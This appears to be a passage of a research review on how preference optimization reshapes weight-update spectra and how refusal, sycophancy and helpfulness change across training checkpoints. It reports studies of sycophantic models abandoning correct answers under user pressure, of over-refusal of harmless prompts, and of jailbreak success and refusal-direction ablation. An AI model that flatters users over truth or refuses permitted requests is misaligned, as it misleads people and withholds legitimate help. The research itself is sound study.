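If staged learning theory carries over to preference optimization, the weight update should gain significant singular modes one at a time. Small transformers trained from random weights show gradual rank growth, but post-training starts from weights that are already trained. Several groups have measured the spectrum (the list of singular values) of the post-training update. In the run with the most detailed published figures, the update was already spread over dozens of modes at the first measurement, and it stayed that way while a few modes grew larger than the rest. None of these studies measured the first steps closely enough to show whether modes appear one at a time.

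### A preference-tuning run measured at intervals

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, followed Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights, through preference tuning on synthetic data. They used LoRA of rank 64 on the attention and feed-forward matrices, so each matrix's update could have at most 64 modes. They computed effective rank from each singular value's share of the total, then took the median over all the adapted matrices:

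| Training step | 31 | 93 | 217 | 837 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median effective rank | 43.57 | 41.48 | 42.60 | 42.03 |

At step 31 the three largest singular values were about 0.0014, 0.0012 and 0.0007, and the others were on the order of 0.0001. By step 837 the top three had grown to 0.0170, 0.0069 and 0.0059. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a compact head of leading modes that forms early, followed by a broad tail that never disappears. They point out that a steady collapse towards a few modes would have kept lowering the effective rank.

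Staged learning would produce a dip in effective rank followed by a recovery. In the two-layer linear network with target strengths 3 and 1, both modes start at one millionth, so the effective rank is initially 2. It falls to 1.00 when the strong mode dominates and rises to 1.75 once the network has learned the weak one. In a one-layer network that starts from zero, the two modes keep a ratio of 3 to 1 throughout, so the effective rank is 1.75 from the first step. But the dip in the Qwen run was only 5%, compared with 50% in the two-layer example, and the update did not consist of just a few modes at any measured step.

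The singular values fit the staged account less well. Under staged learning, the second mode should lag far behind the first and later catch up. In the Qwen run, the second-largest value was 86% of the largest at step 31 and 41% at step 837. The other 61 values must also have grown. If they were roughly equal, an effective rank of 42 would, given the leading values, require each to be about 0.001. That is about ten times its earlier level, while the largest value grew twelvefold. This estimate is rough because the effective rank is a median over many matrices, but it suggests that most modes grew together between the two measurements.

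The run does not rule out stages before step 31. A mode half learned by step 20 could have finished rising before the first reported measurement. A median over matrices could also hide a sequence of modes in some of them.

Zhang and colleagues then compared an early checkpoint with the final one in 12 settings. They used Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, synthetic and benchmark-derived preference data, and two training methods, DPO and GRPO (group relative policy optimization, a reinforcement learning method). In every setting the leading modes became more prominent and a tail remained. The pattern therefore extends beyond one small model, but two checkpoints per run cannot show the order in which the modes grew.

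### Isolating and swapping the leading modes

The size of a mode does not reveal its effect on behaviour, so Zhang and colleagues also intervened on the updates. They trained two DPO adapters from the same base model on synthetic tasks whose answers a program can check. The direct run mostly contained problems that need a lookup or a short calculation, and the deliberate run had more problems that need several steps. They split each finished update into its 16 strongest modes and the remaining 48, then loaded each part into the base model separately. The test problems were of a familiar kind, an unfamiliar kind, or traps designed to expose shortcuts and needless deliberation. With the standard wording, the percentages of correct answers were:

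| Model | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 16.1 | 8.6 | 32.9 |
| Direct run, whole update | 22.6 | 6.3 | 50.6 |
| Direct run, top 16 modes | 0.7 | 4.8 | 21.2 |
| Direct run, other 48 modes | 15.7 | 8.9 | 31.9 |
| Deliberate run, whole update | 21.0 | 1.3 | 46.0 |
| Deliberate run, top 16 modes | 2.6 | 17.5 | 45.4 |
| Deliberate run, other 48 modes | 15.9 | 8.3 | 29.9 |

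On their own, the weaker modes hardly change the base model, while the leading ones change it a lot, often for the worse. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the leading modes account for the visible effect of training. But the separate effects of the two groups don't add up to their combined effect. On familiar problems in the direct run, the leading modes alone lower the score by 15 points and the weaker modes alone lower it by less than one, but together they raise it by 6.5. The weaker modes matter a great deal when the leading ones are present, so testing a mode in isolation can be misleading about what it does.

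The swap test combined the leading modes of one run with the weaker modes of the other. Each model was scored on three kinds of problem, with two wordings of each. When the deliberate run's leading modes were combined with the direct run's weaker ones, the six scores differed by an average of 3.2 points from those of the deliberate leading modes alone, and by 10.8 points from those of the whole deliberate update. For the reverse combination, the average differences from the corresponding direct-run models were 3.4 and 18.3 points. Zhang and colleagues infer that the leading modes carry each run's way of solving problems. The results also show that weaker modes from another run are little better than none, which suggests that the two parts of an update adapt to each other during training.

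In a third test, the team intervened during training, keeping either only the top 16 modes or only the weaker ones after each optimizer step. In the direct run, average accuracy on familiar problems was 13.9% for the base model, 27.8% after ordinary training and 16.3% when only the top modes were kept. Keeping only the weaker modes gave the same averages as the base model to four decimal places, in both runs and on all three kinds of problem. This restriction probably prevented the adapter from learning almost anything, so the result is weak evidence about what the weaker modes could learn.

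The procedure may also have slowed learning by rewriting each adapter as two factors of equal size after discarding modes. Two small balanced factors put training closer to the saddle point than standard LoRA's unequal ones do. If ordinary training skipped this step, as its description implies, part of the gap could come from the rewriting rather than the missing modes. A fairer comparison would rebalance the factors in every condition.

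Zhang and colleagues also replaced some preference pairs with pairs written for other prompts. When they replaced every pair, both runs scored below the base model on all three kinds of problem, but they did not measure how this changed the spectrum. None of these experiments tested refusal, honesty or helpfulness. Because the researchers moved modes in blocks of 16 and 48, the results don't link a behaviour to any single mode.

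### Why SFT and reinforcement learning give different spectra

Liu and colleagues tracked the spectrum during training in eight Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights. They trained on maths problems with rank-16 LoRA, Adam and four learning rates from 0.000005 to 0.005. Under GRPO, effective rank fell during training at every learning rate. Under SFT, it fell at the lowest and highest rates but rose from about step 25 at the two middle rates. Those two rates also gave the best accuracy in the models that benefited from SFT.

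To find the cause, they changed SFT into GRPO one ingredient at a time. Training on the model's own correct answers still gave spectra like those of SFT. The spectra changed when they subtracted the average reward of all the answers sampled for a prompt, as GRPO does. If six of eight answers are correct, the subtraction changes the weight on each correct answer from 1 to 0.25 and on each wrong one from 0 to −0.75. Whatever the eight answers have in common then largely cancels out of the gradient, leaving their differences.

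Liu and colleagues explain the effect with a small quadratic model trained by stochastic gradient descent. Fitting the target concentrates strength in the directions that respond most, in proportion to the learning rate. Gradient noise spreads strength over more directions, in proportion to the square of the learning rate. Subtracting the average weakens the spreading more than the concentration. For example, if shared features have a correlation of 0.8 between two answers and contrasting features a correlation of −0.5, the subtraction keeps 18% of the squared error along shared directions and 70% along directions that combine shared and contrasting features. The model's effective rank falls at both low and high learning rates with subtraction, but without it the rank rises when the learning rate is suitably high.

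DPO resembles the second case. If a preferred answer has reward 1 and a rejected one reward 0, subtracting their average leaves weights of +½ and −½. DPO's first step likewise pushes the two answers in opposite directions with equal weight. The Qwen run shows only a slight concentration of the update, although this similarity might lead one to expect DPO to concentrate it as GRPO does. Liu and colleagues did not test whether DPO does so.

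A falling effective rank does not prove that modes arrive one by one, because it could be the first half of a dip, or the leading modes could be growing faster than the others. The theorem also does not cover early plateaus, since it applies only after a start-up period. The lower effective rank does not always accompany useful learning. In separate runs at the same four rates, Llama-3.2-3B scored 27.0%, 42.4%, 0.2% and 0.0% on grade-school maths after GRPO, so training at the two highest rates removed nearly all of the model's ability to do the task.

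Another finding counts against the simplest version of the linear theory, in which the directions of the modes settle before their strengths grow. Liu and colleagues compared the output directions of the update at step 5 with those at later steps and found that, at small learning rates, they turned much faster under GRPO than under SFT. The strongest mode at one checkpoint may therefore point in a different direction from the strongest mode at the next, and a plot of singular values in order of size cannot show whether the values at different checkpoints belong to the same mode.

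These effective ranks are also not comparable with those from the Qwen run, because Liu and colleagues used shares of the squared singular values, which gives much more weight to the strongest modes. For example, an update with one mode of strength 20 and 63 modes of strength 1 has an effective rank of 40.3 when calculated from the singular values and 2.6 when calculated from their squares. Its stable rank (the sum of squares divided by the largest square) is 1.2.

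### The first mode in reinforcement learning

Earlier work on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards found that the strongest singular mode of the weight update could recover nearly all of the gain in reasoning. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (Ye, Dang et al., 2026) found a large first singular value in almost every layer, followed by a long tail that held most of the sum of squared singular values. The first mode therefore works alone only after researchers scale it up to the size of the whole update. If it held 5% of that sum, they would have to multiply it by about 4.5.

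In one experiment, Ye and colleagues discarded all but the first mode of the weight update after every ten training steps. Training reward was lower than in ordinary training, but accuracy on held-out problems was nearly as high. They suggest that much of the rest of the update fits the training rewards without improving reasoning on new problems.

The weaker modes mattered more on other tests. Ye and colleagues compared five finished models with versions that kept only the enlarged first mode. On SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about safety, four of the five reduced versions scored about four points lower than the finished models. One Qwen2.5-7B model fell from 77.4 to 73.2. The fifth, a Llama model whose training had also included SFT, rose from 45.2 to 66.1. Scores for following instructions fell in four of the five models.

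Ye and colleagues conclude that the weaker modes preserve safety and general knowledge. But enlarging the first mode may have caused the decline, because training never made it that strong. The version with only the first mode scored lower on SafetyBench than the ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 78.3 without the extra reasoning training. Adding the first mode at its original strength would help distinguish the two explanations. SafetyBench tests whether a model recognises the safe answer, not whether it refuses a harmful request.

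### A single gradient step can be top-heavy

Ye and colleagues also derive why these updates have a strong first mode. For one token, the gradient of a weight matrix is the product of two vectors, so it has rank one. A step of size $\eta$ over a batch adds up many such products,

$$\Delta W = \eta \sum_i \delta_i x_i^\top,$$

where $x_i$ is the layer's input for token $i$ and $\delta_i$ is the signal that says how its output should change. If the inputs resemble one another and the signals do too, the products largely point the same way.

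Suppose a batch contains 100 tokens, all input and signal vectors have length 1, and any two inputs have a cosine similarity of 0.6, close to what Tomihari measured for hidden vectors of unrelated texts. Suppose also that any two signals have this similarity, and that the parts in which the vectors differ are perpendicular to each other. The sum then has one mode of strength 60.4 and 99 modes of strength 0.4. This spectrum has a dominant head and a flat tail after a single step, before the modes could have been learned one after another. In DPO the signals for preferred and rejected answers partly cancel, so the head would usually be weaker, but in Im and Li's Yes-or-No setting every update has exactly one mode.

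Further training does not necessarily introduce stages, since the modes of the one-layer linear network keep the same proportions throughout. A low-rank or top-heavy update at the end of training is weak evidence for staged learning, because staged and unstaged runs can end with the same spectrum. Even if the largest singular values emerge early, they may only reflect the average gradient of the first batches. Evidence for stages has to come from changes in the modes' relative strengths during training.

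### Why the whole weight matrix hardly changes

Some studies that measured the whole weight matrix, rather than the update alone, report that post-training leaves its singular values almost unchanged, which seems to contradict the growth of new modes. Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, examined 29 training transitions in 12 families of checkpoints, with models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and methods including SFT, DPO and several kinds of reinforcement learning. The cosine similarity between a matrix's singular values before and after training averaged at least 0.9999 in every transition, even when the update was 29% as large as the original weights.

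A small example shows how a new mode can leave the spectrum almost unchanged:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&0.1\\0&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3&0.1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The update has one mode, of strength 0.1. The singular values of the whole matrix change only from 3 and 1 to 3.002 and 0.999, because the update sends the second input direction to the first output direction and does not strengthen either existing mode. To first order, a singular value changes only if the update has a component along that mode's pair of input and output directions.

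Qi and colleagues tested whether this component matters by removing it from each finished update and measuring accuracy on five maths benchmarks. In 24 of the 25 transitions that had raised average accuracy by at least a point, the average stayed within 4.3 points of the fully trained model's. The exception, a 1.5-billion-weight model trained on the outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, lost 20.3 points and often fell into long loops of reconsidering its answer. In most transitions the component was at most about 1% of the update's squared size, so removing it took away very little. The test was more informative for an 8-billion-weight Qwen model, where the component made up 15%. Removing it lowered the average by 4.3 points, while removing a random component of the same size lowered it by 15.2.

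The choice of what to subtract matters just as much. Qi and colleagues report these average stable ranks for the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 model:

| Matrix | Stable rank |
|---|---|
| Pretrained weights | 140.7 |
| Change during SFT | 156.4 |
| Change during DPO | 20.4 |
| Change from pretraining to the end of DPO | 156.9 |
| Weights after DPO | 140.5 |

The last two rows contain almost no information about DPO, because the much larger SFT update and the pretrained weights dominate them. Seeing which modes DPO adds requires subtracting the SFT checkpoint. In two other families, though, the DPO updates were broader than the SFT updates before them, with stable ranks of 24.0 and 27.4 compared with 10.7 and 19.7. In all three DPO updates, the strongest mode holds only about 4 or 5% of the sum of squares, so they are far from rank one. A rank-16 LoRA adapter could not have produced a stable rank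 above 16.

Small differences between checkpoints need careful interpretation because rounding can distort them. One of the DPO updates was only 0.03% as large as the weights it changed. Many developers store weights to two or three significant digits, and rounding at that precision can erase some small changes and add noise to others, which could thicken the tail.

Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, likewise found almost constant singular values when they trained all the weights of two models on an arithmetic card game. Behaviour changed much more. When they altered the card values, the Llama model's accuracy peaked at 17.5% early in SFT, fell to 9.0% by the end and recovered to 15.4% after reinforcement learning. The singular values of the whole matrix would not have revealed the decline or the recovery.

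### Representation geometry across training stages

In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues measured activations rather than the weight update. They gave models 15,000 passages of text and recorded the last layer's hidden vector for each passage's final token. They then computed an effective rank from how the variance of these vectors is divided among directions. A low effective rank means that the vectors differ along only a few directions.

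In pretraining checkpoints of the OLMo 2 and Pythia models, effective rank collapsed while the learning rate was warming up, then expanded two- to threefold, and later contracted. During the expansion, the models' predictions became more like the statistics of short word sequences in the training data. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, came abruptly during the contraction.

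Li and colleagues trained a simplified model with the usual next-token loss. It went through the same phases, but only when some tokens were much more common than others and the hidden vectors had fewer dimensions than the vocabulary had tokens. When either condition was missing, effective rank expanded steadily and levelled off. Token frequencies and network width can therefore make effective rank rise and fall without a separate stage for each behaviour.

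Li and colleagues studied post-training in Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-weight model based on Llama. The effective rank of its activations rose throughout SFT and DPO and fell during reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, the model solved more problems than the DPO model with 16 attempts at each, but fewer with 256, which suggests that its answers had become less varied. Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational.

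The activations' effective rank can move in the opposite direction from the update's. Suppose the hidden vectors have variances of 9 and 1 along two directions, which gives an effective rank of 1.38. A single-mode update that doubles the activations along the weaker direction raises the variance there to 4 and the effective rank to 1.85. An increase in the activations' effective rank during DPO is therefore compatible with a narrow weight update and does not measure how many modes DPO has added.

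Weak directions also matter in activations. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten strongest directions, Pythia-1B's accuracy on a science quiz fell from 83.8% to 22.5%, whereas removing the strongest directions had little effect. As with the weaker modes in the swap test, a component's size was a poor guide to its effect on performance.

### A measurement that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would save the adapter at every step from the start of preference optimization. This is practical for a small model. A rank-64 adapter for Qwen2.5-0.5B has about 35 million weights, so saving all 837 steps of the run described above would take around 60 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. Researchers would report the singular values for each matrix separately and match modes between neighbouring steps by direction, since their order by size can change.

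Repeating the run with several initial scales of $A$ and several random seeds would help distinguish two explanations. If modes leave a saddle one at a time, a smaller initial scale should delay each mode's growth. If the leading modes only reflect the average gradient, they should start to grow immediately and keep roughly the same relative strengths. Comparing plain gradient descent with Adam, the usual optimizer, would show whether the pattern holds under both.

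At the same checkpoints, the researchers would measure the log-odds of refusing harmful and harmless requests, of giving a true answer over a tempting false one, and of giving a more helpful answer over a less helpful one. When a new mode appeared just before one of these log-odds changed, they would remove only that mode from the update. This should reverse the change in that behaviour and affect the others much less. As a control, they would remove a random component of the same size.

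## Refusal, honesty and helpfulness tracked across checkpoints

No published study appears to have measured refusal, honesty and helpfulness at closely spaced checkpoints of one preference-optimization run, or to have compared their timing with predicted mode strengths. The order the theory suggests (refusal, then helpfulness, then honesty) is therefore untested. Researchers have instead followed refusal alone through single runs, changed the order of the training data, or compared the checkpoints developers release after each training stage. In these experiments, refusal rises, stays flat or falls during DPO, depending on the preference data and the starting model.

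### Refusal circuits during supervised fine-tuning

The most detailed record of refusal within a single run tracks the model's neurons rather than its answers. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) searched for refusal circuits, small sets of neurons that can produce refusals on their own. The search freezes the model's weights and learns an on-off switch for each neuron in the feed-forward layers. It keeps as few neurons as possible while aiming for the model to refuse when only those neurons are on and to comply with harmful requests when only those neurons are off.

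The search found such circuits even in models that had only been pretrained. The base version of Llama-3-8B refused 48% of harmful test prompts and that of Qwen-2.5-7B refused 35%. In both models, a circuit of less than 1% of the neurons refused all of these prompts when tested on its own. Switching off Llama's circuit raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded on HarmBench, another test set, from 48% to 91%, while switching off the same number of random neurons gave 49%. Refusal therefore starts to develop before any fine-tuning. But the isolated circuits were tested only on harmful prompts, so they may not distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

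Yu and colleagues then fine-tuned the base Llama model on refusals and extracted a circuit at each of about 20 checkpoints, starting each search from the previous checkpoint's circuit. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of neurons they share divided by the number that appear in either. Between neighbouring checkpoints, the overlap fell smoothly from 0.98 to 0.78. After several checkpoints, the overlap with the base model's circuit was about 0.60. They do not give the number of training steps between checkpoints or repeat the tracking with other seeds. They also do not plot the refusal rate, so the circuit could have changed before, during or after the behaviour did.

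The search itself may also cause some of the drift. Independent searches at a single checkpoint found circuits that all reproduced refusal but overlapped by only 0.26 on average. A search that starts from an old circuit could therefore move to a nearby one even if the model had not changed. Repeating the search on an unchanged checkpoint would measure this effect.

In a separate experiment, Yu and colleagues confined safety training to the circuit, or to an equal number of random neurons. Llama's HarmBench attack success rate, averaged over four seeds, fell from 50.3% to 5.5% after training the circuit and to 20.3% after training random neurons. Training the circuit was more effective, but the model can learn much of refusal elsewhere. So even if refusal emerges at a predictable time, it need not develop in the same weights in every run.

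### Over-refusal in SFT and DPO

When Yu and colleagues trained Llama with ordinary LoRA, SFT and DPO both lowered the HarmBench attack success rate to 17.0%, but the SFT model refused 18.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest and the DPO model only 2.8%. The SFT data consisted entirely of refusals, while the DPO data paired safe answers with harmful ones, so the gap may come from the data rather than the loss. Qwen showed a smaller gap in the other direction, refusing 28.4% of the harmless prompts after SFT and 34.8% after DPO.

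*Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) plots the rates of over-refusal and of refusal on harmful prompts across SFT checkpoints, for runs trained only on refusals and for runs that mixed refusals with helpful answers. Such curves could show whether over-refusal rises early and falls later, as the theory of linear networks allows, while refusal of harmful prompts keeps rising.

### Training margins and actual refusals

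*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports an extreme case of a DPO margin growing without a change in behaviour. Before doing any safety SFT, the developers tried three times to use DPO to teach refusal to a Brazilian-Portuguese model with about a billion weights, and failed each time. In one attempt, training metrics were nearly perfect, but the model refused none of 16 held-out harmful requests.

The report's explanation is that the margin compares two complete answers, while the model's behaviour depends on the first token it chooses. Suppose training raises the log-probability of each of the 60 tokens in a refusal by 0.5 and leaves the rejected answer unchanged. The gap between the log-ratios is then 30. With $\beta=0.1$, the scaled margin is 3 and the weight on the pair has fallen from 0.5 to 0.05, so little of the training signal remains. But if the first token of the refusal started with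 a probability of 0.1%, it has risen to only 0.16%, and the model will still almost always comply.

Sixteen prompts are too few to establish that nothing changed, because a model that refuses 17% of the time would refuse none of 16 about one time in twenty. The failure is also not general, since standard DPO lowered the average rate of harmful answers from about 85% to 23.5% in a larger experiment, described below, on models whose built-in refusals had been removed. Those models were larger and had learned to refuse once before, which may have made relearning easier.

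### The refusal direction after each stage

Refusal can also be followed through a single direction in a model's activations. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, did this for the one-billion-weight OLMo 2 model, using the checkpoints that its developers released after pretraining, SFT, DPO and two phases of reinforcement learning. At a given layer, the refusal direction is the difference between the average activation on harmful prompts and the average on harmless ones,

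$$\rho = \mu_{\text{harm}} - \mu_{\text{benign}},$$

measured where the model is about to produce the first token of its answer. Ablation removes the component of each activation along $\rho$. If refusals then disappear, the direction was doing the work.

On 60 harmful prompts, the base model rarely refused, and ablating the refusal direction made almost no difference. All four later checkpoints refused nearly every prompt. Ablation already reduced refusals in the SFT model, so a working refusal direction existed before DPO. It reduced them considerably more in the DPO model and its successors, although the direction hardly changed after SFT. DPO may therefore have made refusal depend more on a direction that SFT had established. Labunets cautions that the stages differ in data, objective and optimization history, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of any one of them.

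One direction might seem to support the idea that refusal is a single mode, but its dominance partly reflects how developers write refusals. Labunets considers a matrix with one row per training example, which marks the first token of that example's refusal. Its stable rank is

$$\frac{N}{\max_k c_k},$$

where $N$ is the number of examples and $c_k$ the number that begin with token $k$. If 60 of 80 refusals start with "I", the stable rank is 1.33. If the 80 refusals are divided equally among 16 openings, it is 16. This matrix is one of the ingredients of the gradient, so repetitive openings should concentrate the gradient in few directions.

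To test this, Labunets taught the finished model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different opening tokens, and compared the runs at the first checkpoint where the refusal rate reached 60%. More varied openings gave the activations a higher stable rank and made ablation less effective. The number of directions that refusal occupies therefore depends partly on how the refusals are worded. In the runs with 8 and 16 openings, the effect of ablation peaked within a narrow window of training, so a measurement at one checkpoint can overstate or understate how much refusal depends on the direction.

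### When DPO makes a model refuse less

Refusal can decrease during DPO, although a prediction about when it arrives at that stage assumes that it increases. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared models that had seen either ordinary web text or safety-related text at the end of pretraining. Both versions went through matched SFT and then DPO on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. Over three seeds, DPO reduced refusal of harmful prompts by an average of 9.1 percentage points in the web version and 6.8 points in the safety version.

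The loss was much larger on the unsafe half of XSTest, where harmful prompts resemble harmless ones, than on AdvBench, a set of blatantly harmful requests. On the XSTest prompts it was 15.5 points for the web version and 11.7 for the safety version, compared with 1.6 and 1.0 on AdvBench. A team that tracked only AdvBench would have seen almost no change. The difference between the versions fits the theoretical result that models with similar outputs can respond differently to the same fine-tuning.

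### Imposing an order on the data

Curriculum experiments present training examples in a chosen order, usually from easy to hard. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, tried this with DPO on versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B that lacked their original safety behaviour. For each prompt, they compared the model's answer before DPO with the safe and unsafe answers in the data, and counted the pair as easy if the model's answer was closer in meaning to the safe one.

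The researchers first had to clean the preference data. In one popular safety dataset, 82.2% of the preferred answers were unsafe, because the label only marked the safer of two answers. In another, 87.2% of the rejected answers were safe. Anyone who uses the number of safety pairs in a dataset to predict when refusal emerges would need to check what those pairs reward.

The team trained every model with LoRA of rank 16 and three random seeds, and tested it on three sets of harmful prompts unlike those in training. Averaging over models and test sets gives these rates of harmful answers:

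| Method | Order of the pairs | Reference model | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | Random | Fixed | 23.5% |
| Sequential | Easy to hard | Fixed | 19.3% |
| Curri-DPO | Three stages of rising difficulty, random within each | Updated at each stage | 19.1% |
| Sqrt-Competence | Random draws from a pool that gradually admits harder pairs | Fixed | 13.9% |
| Staged-Competence | Three stages, with a growing pool in each | Updated at each stage | 9.9% |

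The full method, Staged-Competence, also lowered the average success rate of five jailbreak attacks from 37.4% to 20.9%, and over-refusal stayed near zero. The ICML 2026 abstract of *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* gives larger reductions of 16% in harmful answers and 20% in successful attacks.

Sorting the pairs accounts for only 4.2 of the 13.6 points between standard DPO and the full method. The growing pool changes more than the order. Let $d$ be a pair's difficulty rank, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. In Sqrt-Competence, the pool contains the pairs with $d$ below roughly $\sqrt{t/T}$ at step $t$ of $T$, if it starts out very small. Under uniform sampling from the pool, the number of times the model sees a pair, relative to standard DPO, is

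$$\int_{d^2}^{1}\frac{d\tau}{\sqrt{\tau}} = 2(1-d),$$

where $\tau=t/T$. The easiest pairs appear twice as often as in standard DPO and the hardest hardly at all. Some of the benefit may therefore come from training less on hard or badly labelled pairs, whatever their order.

Kumar and colleagues also tracked the margin on held-out pairs during training. Under Staged-Competence, it jumped at each stage boundary, which they attribute to the new tier of harder pairs. Updating the reference model could also cause a jump because it resets the weight on every pair to one half, a tenfold increase for a pair with a scaled margin of 3. Under both explanations, the stages result from the training schedule.

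A benefit from sorting shows that the result of training depends on the path taken, but not which path a model would take by itself, because the experimenters decided when the model saw each pair. Under random sampling, the DPO loss should lead a model to learn easy pairs first, but testing this requires shuffled data and a separate curve for each level of difficulty. The comparison also lacks a hard-to-easy run, which could show whether the direction matters or whether grouping pairs of similar difficulty is enough. All the pairs concern safety, so the experiment can't show the order in which refusal, honesty and helpfulness emerge.

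### A helpful order that models do not follow by themselves

Small transformers provide direct evidence that a beneficial learning order can differ from the natural one. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer models on two conflicting tasks. The model had to copy either the first or the last token of a five-token string, and four solved examples in the prompt showed which. In the balanced condition, both tasks were equally common throughout training. In the imbalanced condition, copying the last token made up 90% of the data at the start and 50% by the end.

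All 100 imbalanced runs learned to solve new examples of both tasks, compared with 22 of the 100 balanced runs. The imbalanced models learned one task after the other, while the successful balanced models learned both at once, so the curriculum produced the sequence that helped.

Bruijns and colleagues then fine-tuned the successful models to refuse one task, with the other task making up 10% of the examples. Models from the imbalanced condition rarely refused the other task, while those from the balanced condition often did, mainly early in fine-tuning, and then partly recovered. A broad mode followed by a narrower one would produce this rise and fall in over-refusal, but the experiment did not measure modes.

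In balanced models, a refusal learned for one task spread to the other, apparently because both tasks relied on the same components. Disabling the second attention layer in these models reduced accuracy on the two tasks to 51.9% and 42.9%. In imbalanced models, it reduced accuracy on copying the first token to 2.1% but left the other task at 99.1%. Further interventions showed that fine-tuning built refusal on whichever components already performed the tasks.

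If the same holds in assistants, the timing of refusal depends partly on which kinds of question the model learned to process separately during pretraining. A model that processes dangerous and harmless chemistry questions through the same components would at first refuse both and only later learn to tell them apart, whereas a model that already separates them could learn selective refusal from the start.

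Order does not always matter. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* also compared different orders of SFT data and found no effect.

### Honesty under pressure from the user

Most of the evidence on honesty over training concerns sycophancy. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found in Anthropic's preference data that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred (recounted in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, 2026). People and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. Sharma and colleagues also tracked sycophancy through RLHF, and many researchers have since attributed it to preference training.

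*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that some forms of sycophancy strengthen after RLHF, but that most of the evidence is observational, which leaves the cause uncertain. The increase could come from the learned reward, the optimization algorithm or their interaction.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compares sycophancy after each training stage in three families of open models. On opinion questions, on subjects such as politics and philosophy, the final models in all three families were more sycophantic than their base models. Most of the increase came during SFT in Tülu 3 and during mid-training (between pretraining and SFT) in SmolLM3. Preference training then left sycophancy unchanged in SmolLM3 but raised it by 7.2 percentage points in Tülu 3, mostly on philosophy questions, which SFT had barely affected.

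Another test in the same paper checks whether a model abandons a correct answer about maths or medicine when the user objects. Preference training made SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 less sycophantic on this test. It made OLMo 3 more sycophantic, but only by 3.3 percentage points, from a rate of about 60%. Even within one model family, sycophancy on different subjects can change at different stages and in opposite directions, so any estimate of when honesty emerges in training would depend on which questions the researchers asked.

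The largest set of checkpoints comes from *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026). It gives models a first-person account of a moral conflict, inserts a verdict as if the model had already given it, and then adds a user's opinion, a bare challenge or a neutral remark. Testing each model with both possible verdicts helps separate yielding to the user from a preference for one side. The study covers 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of models, 504 of them from pretraining. That leaves at most 237 for all later training, or about eight per line, which is enough to compare stages but too few to trace a detailed curve within each.

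### Why honesty may have no single curve

A model scores well on sycophancy tests by holding its position, but an honest model should also change its answer when it has good reason to. In *Resist, Update, Reject*, Yang and Yeung (2026) measured three responses to a source that contradicts the model. The model should resist bare social pressure, follow a source that says it is reliable, and ignore one that says it is no better than chance.

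They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on preference pairs that rewarded resistance to pressure and, with an adjustable weight, acceptance of testimony. None of the labels depended on whether the source was reliable. The table gives the share of correct responses, averaged over two seeds:

| Weight on accepting testimony | Resists pressure | Follows reliable source | Ignores unreliable source |
|---|---|---|---|
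| No training | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.97 | 0.00 |

Before training, the model could partly distinguish the two kinds of source. Afterwards it treated them almost alike, and the weight only determined how readily it gave way. With a weight of 0, honesty would appear to improve on a test of resistance but collapse on a test of whether the model accepts good evidence.

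The trade-off disappeared when the data included reliability. Yang and Yeung had the source state its probability of being right, and rewarded the model for changing its answer only when that probability exceeded the strength of its own initial belief. After 180 steps of DPO, the model chose correctly in 84% of cases over three seeds, up from 64% before training. SFT on the same target answers reached only 50%. Both the loss and the coverage of the data therefore affect whether the ability develops. These results were measured at the end of training, so they do not show whether the three responses improved together or in sequence.

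### Predicting helpfulness from the preference data

For helpfulness, the closest work to a forecast is *Anatomy of Post-Training*, in which Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) try to identify what a preference dataset will teach before anyone trains on it. They use a sparse autoencoder to break a model's activations into recurring features that people can often interpret. They then look for features that differ significantly between preferred and rejected answers, and treat each one as a hypothesis about what DPO will change.

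The method pointed to heavier styling, more sycophancy and weaker safeguards when applied to Dolci, the preference data for Olmo 3. Models trained on Dolci did become less resistant to jailbreaks than their SFT starting point. Ettinger and colleagues' safety score for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, however, rose by half a point during DPO. The two results concern different models and tests, but they show that a small change in an overall safety score is weak evidence of how each part of it changed.

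Bhalla and colleagues give a simple account of why one dataset changes several behaviours. If the reward combines independent judgments of separate concepts, the best policy under it satisfies

$$\log \pi^\star(y\mid x) = \log \pi_0(y\mid x) + \frac1\beta\sum_i \log c_i(x,y) + K(x).$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $c_i$ scores how strongly answer $y$ expresses concept $i$, and $K$ depends only on the prompt. Correctness, tone and layout each add a term. The sum describes where training would end if it reached the optimum, and has no variable for time. Two concepts with equal terms could develop at very different speeds, because speed also depends on how the network represents them.

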